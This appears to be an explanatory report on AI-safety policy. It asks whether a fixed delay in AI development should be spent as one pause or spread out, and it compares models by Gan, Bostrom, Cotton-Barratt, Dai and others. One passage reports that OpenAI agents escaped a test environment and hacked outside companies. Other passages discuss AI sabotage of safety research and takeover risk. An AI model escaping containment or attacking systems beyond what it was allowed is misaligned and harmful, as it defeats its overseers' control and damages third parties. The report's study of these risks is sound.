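# Concentrated and spread-out delays in AI development: which buys more safety?

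## What does it mean to concentrate or spread out a delay in AI development?

Since at least 2022, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have argued over whether to slow its development to gain time to prevent a catastrophe. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines this catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Most of the argument is about whether to slow down at all. A narrower question, once people have settled on an amount of delay, is whether to concentrate it or spread it out.

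Suppose governments or companies can delay AI development by twelve months in total. They could concentrate the delay by stopping development for twelve months at a time they choose, or spread it out by slowing development until it is twelve months behind. The most powerful systems arrive on the same date either way. But the choice changes which AI systems people have during the extra time, which affects what researchers can learn from those systems and how much damage the systems can do.

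### Basic concepts

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

A developer divides its compute between serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and looking for better methods) and safety research. Safety research includes alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and testing. These uses compete for the same chips, so a developer that slows down has to decide how to use the chips it frees up.

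AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors, so that research speeds up as they improve. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the term "Automated Coder" for the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. Median forecasts for this milestone within the group range from 2027 to 2030. The takeoff period runs from that milestone until AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the group's worked example, it lasts a year and a half if nobody slows it down.

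Crunch time is the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* gives several reasons why a month of delay may be worth more during crunch time than earlier: safety researchers have stronger models to work with, they can see better what the dangerous systems will look like, and governments are more likely to be paying attention. People may not recognise crunch time when it comes, which complicates any plan to save the delay for it.

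A lead is how many months the leading developer or country is ahead of its closest rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, longer than the current lead, because much Chinese progress comes from copying the outputs and methods of American models. That catch-up time is one reason why twelve months is so often given as the length of delay available.

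An overhang is the extra chips, better algorithms and unspent money that build up during a restraint and allow faster progress when it ends. If companies stop training larger models for a year while chip factories keep running, the first model trained afterward may be a bigger jump than any single model would otherwise have been.

### A fixed budget and four ways to use it

The delay budget is the total time by which people can hold AI development back, compared with going at full speed. Measuring it requires a full-speed path, meaning the date at which each level of capability would have arrived without any restraint. Gan compares those dates with the actual ones and takes the largest gap:

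D = max over F of [t(F) − t₀(F)]

Here F is a level of capability, t₀(F) is the date it arrives at full speed, and t(F) is the date it arrives under the restraint. Gan uses the largest gap between these dates, not just the gap at the end, because a rival could overtake the leader at any level along the way. A developer that falls fifteen months behind its full-speed schedule and then recovers to twelve has used fifteen months of its budget.

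With the total delay fixed at twelve months, the only remaining choice is how to distribute it. In an early pause, developers stop near the start of the path, wait twelve months and then resume at full speed, so every later milestone arrives a year late. In a late pause, they go at full speed until the systems are close to dangerous and then stop for twelve months, so the earlier milestones arrive on time and only the last ones arrive late. In a steady slowdown, developers never stop, but capability rises more slowly than it could, and the delay grows gradually until it reaches twelve months at the end.

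The remaining shape is a series of short stops, such as a three-month wait each time a developer reaches a new level of capability. Each stop resembles a pause, but the series spreads the delay over several generations of AI. In this report, the two pauses count as concentrated delays, and the slowdown and the short stops count as spread-out delays.

A moratorium with no end date falls outside the comparison. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a forum post, distinguishes a moratorium as a complete strategy from methods that only slow AI down. Only the slowing methods provide a quantity of delay that can be concentrated or spread out. Treating that quantity as fixed is a simplification, since a delay today may change how much delay is available later.

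### Spreading over months and spreading over capability levels

Spreading out a delay can mean spreading it evenly over the calendar or evenly over the levels of capability that AI passes through. The two are the same only if capability rises at a constant speed, which it probably would not do during a takeoff.

In Gan's numerical scenario, capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top experts. The full-speed path takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Over that time, compute grows eightfold. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so this growth makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. The AI models that carry out the research also become ten times as productive. Together, these changes make research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

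Development is therefore very slow for a year and then speeds up sharply. It reaches the midpoint of the capability range only at month 15.1 and covers the upper half in the last 3 months. Gan's equations imply that the first quarter of the range takes about 11 months and the last quarter about one month.

Stretching the whole path evenly from 18 months to 30 makes every stage take 1.67 times as long. The lower half of the range goes from 15 months to 25, gaining 10, and the upper half goes from 3 months to 5, gaining 2. The last quarter, with the strongest systems, gains about 20 days. An even slowdown therefore puts five-sixths of the added time in the weaker half of the range, while a 12-month pause can put all twelve months at whichever single level the people in charge pick.

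Stretching every stage by the same factor adds time in proportion to how long each stage would have taken anyway, so the fastest stages get the least extra time. To spread a twelve-month delay evenly over capability instead, with six months for each half of the capability range, developers would have to make the lower half take 40 percent longer and the upper half take three times as long, slowing development more and more as their systems improved.

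Short stops can follow either pattern, depending on what triggers them. If developers stop for a month after every month and a half of work, ten of the twelve stops fall in the lower half of the range and two in the upper half, as in the even stretch. If they instead stop for three months at each of one-fifth, two-fifths, three-fifths and four-fifths of the range, each half gets six months of delay. The table gives the time spent in each half, rounded to whole months.

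| Use of the twelve months | Lower half of the range | Upper half of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 15 | 3 |
| Early pause, at the start | 27 | 3 |
| Late pause, at three-quarters of the range | 15 | 15 |
| Even stretch | 25 | 5 |
| Four stops, evenly spaced by capability | 21 | 9 |

In practice, a regulator might slow development by limiting compute, which gives an even more lopsided result. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research. Holding that share to 7.7 percent uses up the same twelve months of delay, but by the same equations about eleven of them fall in the lower half of the capability range, because total compute keeps growing and the fixed share supports more research every month. The AI Futures Project considers this a defect of its own proposal for fixed compute shares, because most of the added time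 comes at relatively low levels of capability and the group would rather have it late.

The 18-month figure is a judgment, and Gan presents the scenario as showing what such judgments imply, not as an estimate. The size of the contrast depends mostly on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Without that effect, and with the 18 months unchanged, the halfway point comes at about month 11 instead of month 15. An even stretch then adds 7.5 months to the lower half and 4.5 to the upper, a much milder imbalance. "Half the capability range" also depends on Gan's scale, since there is no agreed unit for measuring whether one AI system is halfway to another. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because an even slowdown adds most of its time early if progress accelerates.

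The table also assumes that development resumes after a pause at the speed it had before. An overhang could make it resume faster.

### Where the question came from

The idea of a limited stock of delay predates the models. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Grace also listed reasons against slowing down, some of them about timing. Fast progress now might be smoother, with fewer sudden jumps that catch people unprepared. Hardware spending might also follow an underlying curve, so that pushing ahead today would mean slower growth later and more time with AI that is informative but not yet catastrophic.

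Another argument on Grace's list is that it may be better to use the "slowing budget later" if safety research works better on more advanced AI and only a certain amount of slowing is possible, for instance because a developer has a limited lead. Grace also describes the extreme version, getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping. Grace thought these arguments plausible but "also plausibly wrong", and knew of no decisive analysis of any of them.

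Three months later, the question of pausing reached the general public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March. The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. It called for an early pause, beginning immediately, and did not compare this with other uses of the same six months.

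That comparison came up later in 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that no participant defended the simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have slowed them down or helped anyone. The post contrasts this with a "surgical pause", which developers would save for just before dangerous AI and keep shorter than their lead. This raises the question of which six months a six-month pause should cover. Both options are single pauses, and the comparison did not yet include a slowdown of equal length.

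The question of whether to concentrate or spread out a delay arose in 2026 in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a forum question-and-answer session on a series of essays about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. One commenter argued for pausing immediately and using the time to make AI better at philosophy and strategy. Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, the research organisation behind the essays, replied that a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with such problems. The commenter asked why there could be only one pause, since a first might make a second easier.

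Davidson answered that he usually thought of pausing as having "limited chips" to spend, and then asked whether it was better to slow down or to pause, "holding fixed the total delay relative to 'full speed ahead'". He guessed that slowing down was better, because developers could then correct their alignment methods as problems arose. He gave no calculation for this guess, and he had called his earlier comments on the subject very tentative. The guess also fits poorly with his preference for a late pause. If late time is worth ten times as much, an even slowdown of the kind worked out above would use most of the delay too early. A slowdown that tightened as AI improved would fit both views better.

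By July 2026 the choice was becoming a practical one. That month, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, its chief executive Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, also asked the US government that month to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

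## Does each extra month of delay buy less safety than the one before?

Delay has diminishing returns if each extra month reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than the month before, and increasing returns if it reduces the risk by more. Both patterns describe the total amount of delay, so knowing which one holds isn't enough to tell whether many small delays are better than one long pause. That also depends on how quickly returns fall within each level of AI capability and on how much the levels differ.

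### Why research usually has diminishing returns

Much of the benefit people expect from a delay comes from safety research, which tends to get harder once the easy problems are solved. In a series of posts on research priorities, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of the total effort in a field with many separate problems adds about the same benefit. If going from 100 to 200 researcher-years produces ten good results, the next ten take another 200 researcher-years and the ten after that take another 400.

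The derivation mainly assumes that problems range smoothly in difficulty from easy to thousands of times harder, and that the hard ones are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. A field then has about as many problems that take one to two years as problems that take two to four, so each group takes twice as much work as the one before and brings the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly this pattern whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or work on all of them at once, although returns fall somewhat more slowly in the second case.

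Research has mostly shown diminishing returns in the past. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have other causes too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives computer hardware and agriculture as further examples, where steady progress has required more and more research labour.

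The law does not hold at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones, where four times as many contributors meant twice as many first-rate ones. Research on how to control a new kind of AI is a young field, so its returns may diminish more slowly than the logarithmic law implies.

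The law also concerns effort, which can vary from month to month. If resources grow exponentially, logarithmic returns to resources become constant returns to time, and the twelfth month is worth as much as the first. The forum post *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that people can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more if AI arrives later, partly because they have the chance to expand resources. Returns to a pause therefore fall fastest when the same people work with the same computers throughout.

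### Why the total does not settle the distribution

Suppose D months of delay, used as well as possible, increase safety by 3·ln(1 + D/6) in arbitrary units. The first twelve months then add 3.30 and the next twelve add only 1.53, so returns diminish.

This curve fits a world in which three levels of AI matter equally and d months of delay at any one of them increase safety by ln(1 + d/2), so the best plan is to split the delay equally among the levels. It also fits a world in which only the last level matters and d months there increase safety by 3·ln(1 + d/6), so the best plan is to put all the delay at that level. So someone who knew the curve for total delay exactly would still not know whether to spread the delay out or concentrate it.

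The best way to distribute a delay depends on the marginal return at each level of AI capability, meaning the safety that a little more time there would add. If an extra week with strong AI would add more safety than the last week with weak AI, moving a week from weak to strong raises the total. The gain shrinks as more time is moved, and it reaches zero when the two marginal returns are equal. In the best distribution, all the levels that get some delay have the same marginal return, and a level gets none if even its first week would add less than that. This rule assumes diminishing returns within each level. If returns keep increasing instead, putting all the delay at one level adds more safety than splitting it.

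An illustration with invented numbers shows what the rule implies. People have twelve months to distribute over three levels of AI, and d months at a level bring a gain of w·ln(1 + d/2). The weight w is how much that level matters. The 2 can stand for safety work already done at that level, measured in months at the pace of the delay, so that two months of delay double the total. The marginal return is the derivative of the gain:

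w / (2 + d)

With equal weights, the marginal returns are equal when each level gets 4 months. Now let the last level count four times as much as each of the others, perhaps because most of the danger comes from the strongest systems. If each of the two earlier levels gets d months, the last gets 12 − 2d, and the rule requires

1 / (2 + d) = 4 / (14 − 2d)

The solution is d = 1, so the earlier levels get 1 month each and the last gets 10.

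| Months at the three levels | Gain with weights 1, 1 and 1 | Gain with weights 1, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 3.30 | 6.59 |
| 1, 1 and 10 | 2.60 | 7.98 |
| 0, 0 and 12 | 1.95 | 7.78 |

With weights of 1, 1 and 4, a single pause at the last level gains almost as much as the best plan, while an even spread gains about 17 percent less than the best plan. With equal weights, the single pause gains about 41 percent less than the best plan.

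Putting all twelve months at the last level is the best plan once that level counts at least seven times as much as each of the others, because even the twelfth month there is then worth more than the first month anywhere else. Davidson's tenfold guess in favour of a later pause would exceed that threshold. If the 2 in the formula is replaced with a 6, returns fall more slowly and the threshold drops from seven to three, so a single pause is best even with weights of 1, 1 and 4.

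Levels also differ in how long they last at full speed. In Gan's scenario, the four quarters of the capability range take about 11, 4, 2 and 1 months. If the quarters matter equally and the safety gained in each depends on the logarithm of the total time spent there, the rule adds time to the shortest quarters until they are equally long. The first quarter gets nothing, and the others get about 2⅓, 4⅓ and 5⅓ months, so each of those three lasts a little over six months.

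This plan gains 3.46. A twelve-month pause in the last quarter gains 2.56, an even stretch of the whole path 2.04, and an early pause 0.74. The best plan is therefore a spread-out delay that slows development more as AI improves. The even stretch, with most of its time in the early stages, does worse than the late pause. The calculation covers only the benefit of research, not the danger of running strong systems for longer, and it assumes that research done in one quarter is of no use in the next.

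### When a short stop is too short

A stop takes time to become productive, because managers have to move staff and computers to safety work, and researchers have to build tests for a new model before they can learn from the results. This section has so far ignored that delay and treated the first day of every stop as being as productive as any other. The Global Priorities Project illustrates the general case with a task that has a predictable part of 1,000 units and a further part of unknown difficulty. No amount of work below 1,000 units can complete the task, so returns are far from logarithmic at the start.

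In the illustration, even a short minimum useful length removes the small advantage of spreading out the delay. Suppose each stop loses half a month to preparation. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the single twelve-month pause then gains 7.64, compared with 7.57 for the best plan with two stops and 7.46 for the best with three.

With equal weights, spread-out stops can lose more time to preparation and still beat a single pause. If each stop loses two months, two stops of six months gain 2.20, three stops of four months gain 2.08, and a single pause gains 1.79. If each loses four months, the three short stops achieve nothing and the single pause is best. A steady slowdown may avoid some of this loss, because staff don't have to switch to other work and back. Nobody has measured the weights, the rate at which returns fall or the time lost to preparation, so this illustration can't show which plan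 is actually best.

### Can a longer delay have increasing returns?

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, and the philosopher William MacAskill debated the question in an online exchange. Dai thought humanity would probably need to pause for several decades to solve some problems other than an AI takeover. For instance, people may have to understand consciousness before they can protect the welfare of AI systems. They may also have to work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds or fails in order to defend against manipulation by AI.

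MacAskill preferred to ask how much expected value each length of delay adds. He considered a period of rapid progress driven by AI improving its own software, and argued that the value of prolonging it rises no faster than the logarithm of its length. On a logarithmic curve, extending the period from six months to a year adds as much value as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

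He suspected that returns fall even faster than that. He thought problem-solving usually works that way, and the benefit ends once a problem is completely solved. Relatively short pauses also bring gains of their own, such as keeping people from being caught by surprise. If MacAskill's logarithm is right, adding twelve months to a six-month period is worth over eleven times as much as adding them to a ten-year one.

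A commenter on Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) considered the interval between people understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future, which would make each extra month worth less than the one before. Another commenter expected the interval to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

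Dai replied that the case for a long pause does not logically depend on the shape of the returns curve, but named three large sources of increasing returns.

One is that a good outcome may require people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. Dai gave a function to illustrate this:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

Let f(x) be the chance of solving one problem with a delay of length x. With no delay the chance is one half, and every ten units of delay halve the chance of failure. If people must solve four such problems and the chances are independent, the chance of solving all four is f(x)⁴.

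| Delay x | Chance of solving one problem | Gain since the previous row | Chance of solving all four | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | | 0.063 | |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.254 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.586 | 0.270 |
| 30 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.772 | 0.186 |

For a single problem, each extra month of delay adds less safety than the one before. When all four problems must be solved, the gain from each extra month first rises and then falls, because solving one problem helps little while the others will probably remain unsolved, and helps more as the others become likely to be solved. The gain peaks at x = 10, when each problem has a three-quarters chance of being solved. With ten problems, it would keep rising until each had a nine-tenths chance, at about x = 23.

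Another source is human intelligence enhancement. If people with enhanced intelligence grew up during the pause, each new generation of them could speed up the work considerably. The last source is a threshold in collective judgement. Humanity might eventually understand the situation well enough to choose a good policy on AI, such as continuing the pause until the risk was acceptable. The final effort needed to reach that point would then be very valuable.

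These arguments are weaker for a delay of twelve months. Dai gave no unit for x, but years fit a discussion of pauses that last decades. If x is in years, the twelfth month adds only about 12 percent more than the first, so returns over the year are close to constant. Enhancement would take too long to help, since a commenter on Soares's post thought that highly enhanced adults could exist in about 30 years. A threshold in judgement could fall within any given year, but nobody knows which. Dai and MacAskill can therefore both be right, because Dai is discussing decades and MacAskill months.

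Concentrating delay may be the wrong choice even where returns increase with total delay. Suppose that each of Dai's four problems appears at a different level of AI, and that researchers can only work on it there. Ten years at each level give a 0.316 chance of solving all four. Forty years at one level give a 0.97 chance of solving that problem but leave the other three at 0.5 each, for an overall chance of 0.12. An even spread is best because all four problems must be solved, even though returns to total delay increase all the way to forty years.

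### Does management matter more than length?

Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues that good management matters much more than the length of a pause. For a late, government-imposed pause, Kwa would rather have one year led by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, than three years led by the average head of an AI lab.

The argument assumes that AI systems will do most of the safety research. The speed of that research would then depend on which systems managers can trust and how well people understand the findings. Managers have to choose a model that is strong enough to work quickly but not so strong that they risk sabotage. They also have to interpret unclear evidence about whether a model is safe, and find improvements that make it faster without making it more dangerous. Kwa expects these choices to make more than a tenfold difference to the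 rate of progress, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense political effort.

In the logarithmic formula, the gain depends on the amount of work completed, so one year at ten times the usual speed is worth ten years at the usual speed. That is more than Kwa's alternative of three years. The tenfold figure is a guess, though, and Kwa lists ways the argument could fail. For example, humans might have to do the safety research themselves because its results are harder to check than those of capability research. Managers would then gain less speed from choosing the right AI.

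The best way to distribute a delay also depends on how well companies plan for it. Each stop loses some time to preparation, but a company that has planned ahead loses less. With staff, tests and computers ready, it could benefit from stops that would be too short for an unprepared company.

One reader rejected the premise that a pause of fixed length would solve the problem, and expected everyone to die immediately after it ended. On this view, three years are worth three times as much as one because people get to live through them, and better management changes little. Kwa asked whether the reader meant that the extra years were worth more than the chance of solving alignment. The reader said yes, absolutely, if the world had settled on a fixed length instead of waiting until the AI was aligned, and yes with less confidence otherwise. If the reader is right, each extra year is worth as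 much as the one before, and it makes no difference whether the delay is concentrated or spread out, as long as the catastrophe arrives on the same date.

### Research that must happen in sequence

Extra people or AI systems can replace extra months only if the work can be divided among them and done at the same time. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a simplified model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join.

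If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that finished all 900 parallel person-years but brought AI forward by two years would be fatal, because it would leave the long pieces a year short. The model also implies that returns to delay are extremely uneven. A twelve-month delay would turn failure into success if AI would otherwise arrive after 24.5 years, but would achieve nothing if it would otherwise arrive after 20.

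Soares expects theoretical work to be the most sequential, because it depends on first finding the right concepts. In the worst case, a field may have to wait for new researchers who grew up with half-finished ideas and can see past them. Observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people. One commenter objected that the post's examples were all theoretical and that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Someone replied that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once someone worked out what to build.

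How a delay is distributed matters when the sequential work needs a particular kind of AI. A mathematician developing a theory of how minds work gains twelve months from any plan that postpones dangerous AI by twelve months. But a team that trains a model, tests it, finds a fault and trains it again needs those months to come when models of that kind exist. If the faults only appear in strong systems and each round takes three months, a one-month stop at that level is too short for even one round.

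AI systems that do research may reduce such limits without removing them. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a given state of technology can only absorb so much research effort at once. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

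Trammell identifies two such limits in AI research. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. Researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs doing research should find this easier than humans do, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time improvement when AIs take over the research.

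Trammell writes about research that makes AI more capable, but experiments in safety research have the same structure. If a million AI researchers could all work usefully at once, they might solve most of the accessible problems in the first weeks at a new level, and further months there would add little. That would favour spreading the delay over more levels. If they mostly have to wait for experiments, each month brings another round of results, so later months keep more of their value and the case for a long delay at the most important level is stronger.

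There is little direct evidence on which is closer to the truth. Kwa examined a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The record had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.92. Returns diminished sharply when Kwa measured effort by lines of code added, but not at all when Kwa used the number of people who had bookmarked the project, a rough indicator of attention. A critic pointed out that many improvements probably came from elsewhere in the field, so neither measure captured the effort behind them. The contest was also about training speed rather than safety.

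Trammell calls the limit on parallel work an important and barely studied empirical question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how far they can replace time. A similar experiment on safety problems, run for several lengths of time and with models of different strength, would provide the two facts needed to apply the rule of equal marginal returns.

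## Is safety research more productive early or close to dangerous AI?

The case for a late delay depends largely on the belief that safety research becomes more productive as AI approaches the dangerous level. Davidson guessed, without giving a calculation, that a later pause would do ten times as much good. One reader of Kwa's argument about management went further, also without a calculation, and said they would rather have one year with AI close to superintelligence than a hundred years of alignment research with AI held at its current level.

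### Reasons to save time for the end

Besides stronger models to study and a clearer view of the danger, researchers working close to dangerous AI have AI that can do much of the safety work. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) adds another reason that time is more useful late. Making a model safe takes extra time and resources, often called the alignment tax, and a developer can only spend them on a dangerous model once that model exists. If retraining and testing the model takes three months, a three-month delay several years earlier doesn't give the developer that time. A leading developer that has already used up its lead may not have those three months.

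Stein-Perlman also lists changes that could make late time worth less. More people will be trying to influence AI by then, and the world may be changing too fast for anyone to plan well. Training new researchers takes years, so extra time for that is probably worth more early. Stein-Perlman concludes that late time is on the whole more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for a single goal.

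Some historical evidence supports this view. One contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing described the years before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments, and the contributor thought that little of this applied to modern systems. Davidson thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have produced almost nothing useful. If both are right, time very early on can be nearly worthless for safety research, but it doesn't follow that the last year before dangerous AI is worth more than the year before it.

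Another argument is that without a pause, people would have very little time to do safety research close to dangerous AI. In an online exchange, a sceptic doubted that a one-year pause would help much, because safety research depends on feedback from developing AI and using it in the real world. Another participant replied that a fast takeoff would disrupt this feedback anyway. AI could go from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in less than a year, and it would be able to take over the safety work but not yet be far beyond human ability for only a few months of that time.

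The participant proposed a two-year delay around that point. Companies could keep selling and applying their models but not increase their general capabilities. Without the delay, developers might put about 7 percent of their effort into alignment for a few months. With it, they might put in about 70 percent for two years, which is ten times the effort for ten times as long, or a hundred times as much work. The participant guessed that this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third.

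Only part of this gain depends on the delay being late. A tenfold increase comes from moving people and computers from capability research to safety research, and developers could also do that in an earlier pause.

### The critical window

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero calls the most valuable period a critical window, the range of capabilities in which preparation achieves the most but AI is not yet seriously dangerous. For misalignment, this is when researchers can run realistic experiments, including on models they deliberately train to misbehave, and when AI helps most with safety work. Other risks have different windows. The window for mass unemployment might open when AI starts to displace workers and governments become willing to act.

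The aim of a delay is then to maximise the useful work people do inside the window. Staying there longer may not help by itself. If companies keep powerful models for months without preparing, thieves have more time to steal them and other developers have more time to build their own.

The window has no clear start or end, and people may not know when they are in it. Calero considers this a reason not to rely on a single full pause. If developers stop too early, they spend the pause on research that achieves little and learn nothing more about when the window is. With a slowdown, they keep getting new evidence and can slow down further as the danger becomes clearer.

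The most productive capability level can also rise during a delay, because once researchers have done the useful work at one level, they may need a somewhat stronger model to make further progress. Calero suggests slowing down on the way into the window, pausing there, and then letting capability rise slowly again. This uses most of the delay late but spreads it over several levels.

### Bostrom's model of a pause after AGI

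In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies the idea that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. He asks when people should launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately does not define precisely. Launching means deploying an AGI at scale, so developers can have one and study it under controlled conditions before launch.

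Let p₀ be the risk of human extinction if people launched AGI today. Safety work reduces this risk at a rate that depends on the phase:

p = p₀ · exp(−Σ rₖΔtₖ), with rₖ = −ln(1 − gₖ)

Here Δtₖ is the time spent in phase k before the launch, and gₖ is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes in that phase. Phase 1 is the period before AGI exists, when researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theory. Four more phases follow once they have AGI.

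| Phase | State of safety research | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AGI to study | 0 to 20 years | 5 or 10% | 0.4 or 0.9% |
| 2a | First experiments on the AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% |
| 2b | Easiest problems solved | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| 2c | Harder problems remain | 5 years | 5 or 10% | 0.4 or 0.9% |
| 2d | Only fundamental research remains | No limit | 2% | 0.2% |

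With the lower rate in Phase 1, a month in Phase 2a achieves more than twenty times as much as a month before AGI. The first twelve months after AGI arrives remove 43 percent of the remaining risk, while an extra twelve months beforehand remove 5 percent. Bostrom assumed these rates to show what would follow if progress were fastest just after AGI arrives, so they aren't independent evidence that it would be.

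Waiting does harm in the model because people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that people now alive will live another 40 years on average, so about 2.5 percent of them die each year. After a successful launch, better medicine would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. The main version also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, that people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, and that they are somewhat averse to risk.

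A pause is worth continuing as long as it reduces risk enough to make up for these losses. The pause lengths that Bostrom reports imply that waiting is worthwhile until the extinction risk falls to about 2.5 percent in Phase 2a, about 10 percent in Phase 2b, and, at the lower rate, about 31 percent in Phase 2c.

Suppose AGI is available now and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Phase 2a lowers the risk to 14 percent and Phase 2b lowers it to 10.5 percent. The best pause ends at that point, after 1.3 years, because another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best pause lasts 6.3 years, and people launch AGI with a 32 percent risk.

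Bostrom also considers the case where people can both shorten Phase 1 and pause after it. The table below uses the scenario in which AGI is ten years away and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk per year until then. The launch times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the risks at launch follow from its formula.

| Risk if launched today | Best launch if AGI arrives in ten years | Risk at launch | Best launch if AGI can arrive sooner | Risk at launch |
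|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | In 10.1 years | 2.7% | In 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | In 10.3 years | 8.3% | In 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 50% | In 11.3 years | 15.6% | In 1.3 years | 26.1% |
| 80% | In 11.3 years | 25.0% | In 7.2 years | 30.9% |

With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks that in practice the arrival of AGI would be much harder to control than the pause afterward.

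With a starting risk of 50 percent, speeding up raises the risk at launch from 16 to 26 percent. It is still the better choice in the model because about 22 percent of people now alive would die during the ten years of waiting.

### How counting only people now alive drives the result

Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people now alive, so the loss from extinction includes the very long lives they would have after a successful launch, but not the lives of anyone born later. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. Because 40 is only about 3 percent of 1,400, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the risk of extinction exceeds 97 percent.

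If future generations count too, extinction is far worse and deaths during a delay matter relatively less. Bostrom notes that he took that view in a 2003 paper and found that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a gamble with a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who mainly value their own survival should accept even more risk.

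The best length of pause for people now alive also depends on how much they lose by waiting. If AGI is available now with a 50 percent risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 when medical progress sharply reduces deaths before the launch. It rises to 14.9 years if people also discount each later year by 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. One critic complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of such medical progress without estimating how likely it is.

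When the delay budget is fixed, these disagreements matter much less. An early pause, a late pause and a slowdown that each postpone the launch by twelve months lead to the same number of deaths from ageing and disease. The choice between them then depends on the assumption about research, which favours a late pause whether or not future people count. The advice to speed up first doesn't apply here, because it depends on reducing the total delay.

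The model also can't show whether to spread a late delay over several systems, because it contains only one. Each new generation of AI may bring its own burst of rapid safety progress like Phase 2a. If so, four three-month pauses, each at a new generation, would remove 70 percent of the risk, compared with 43 percent for a single twelve-month pause. This assumes that everything researchers achieve on earlier generations still protects against the last one.

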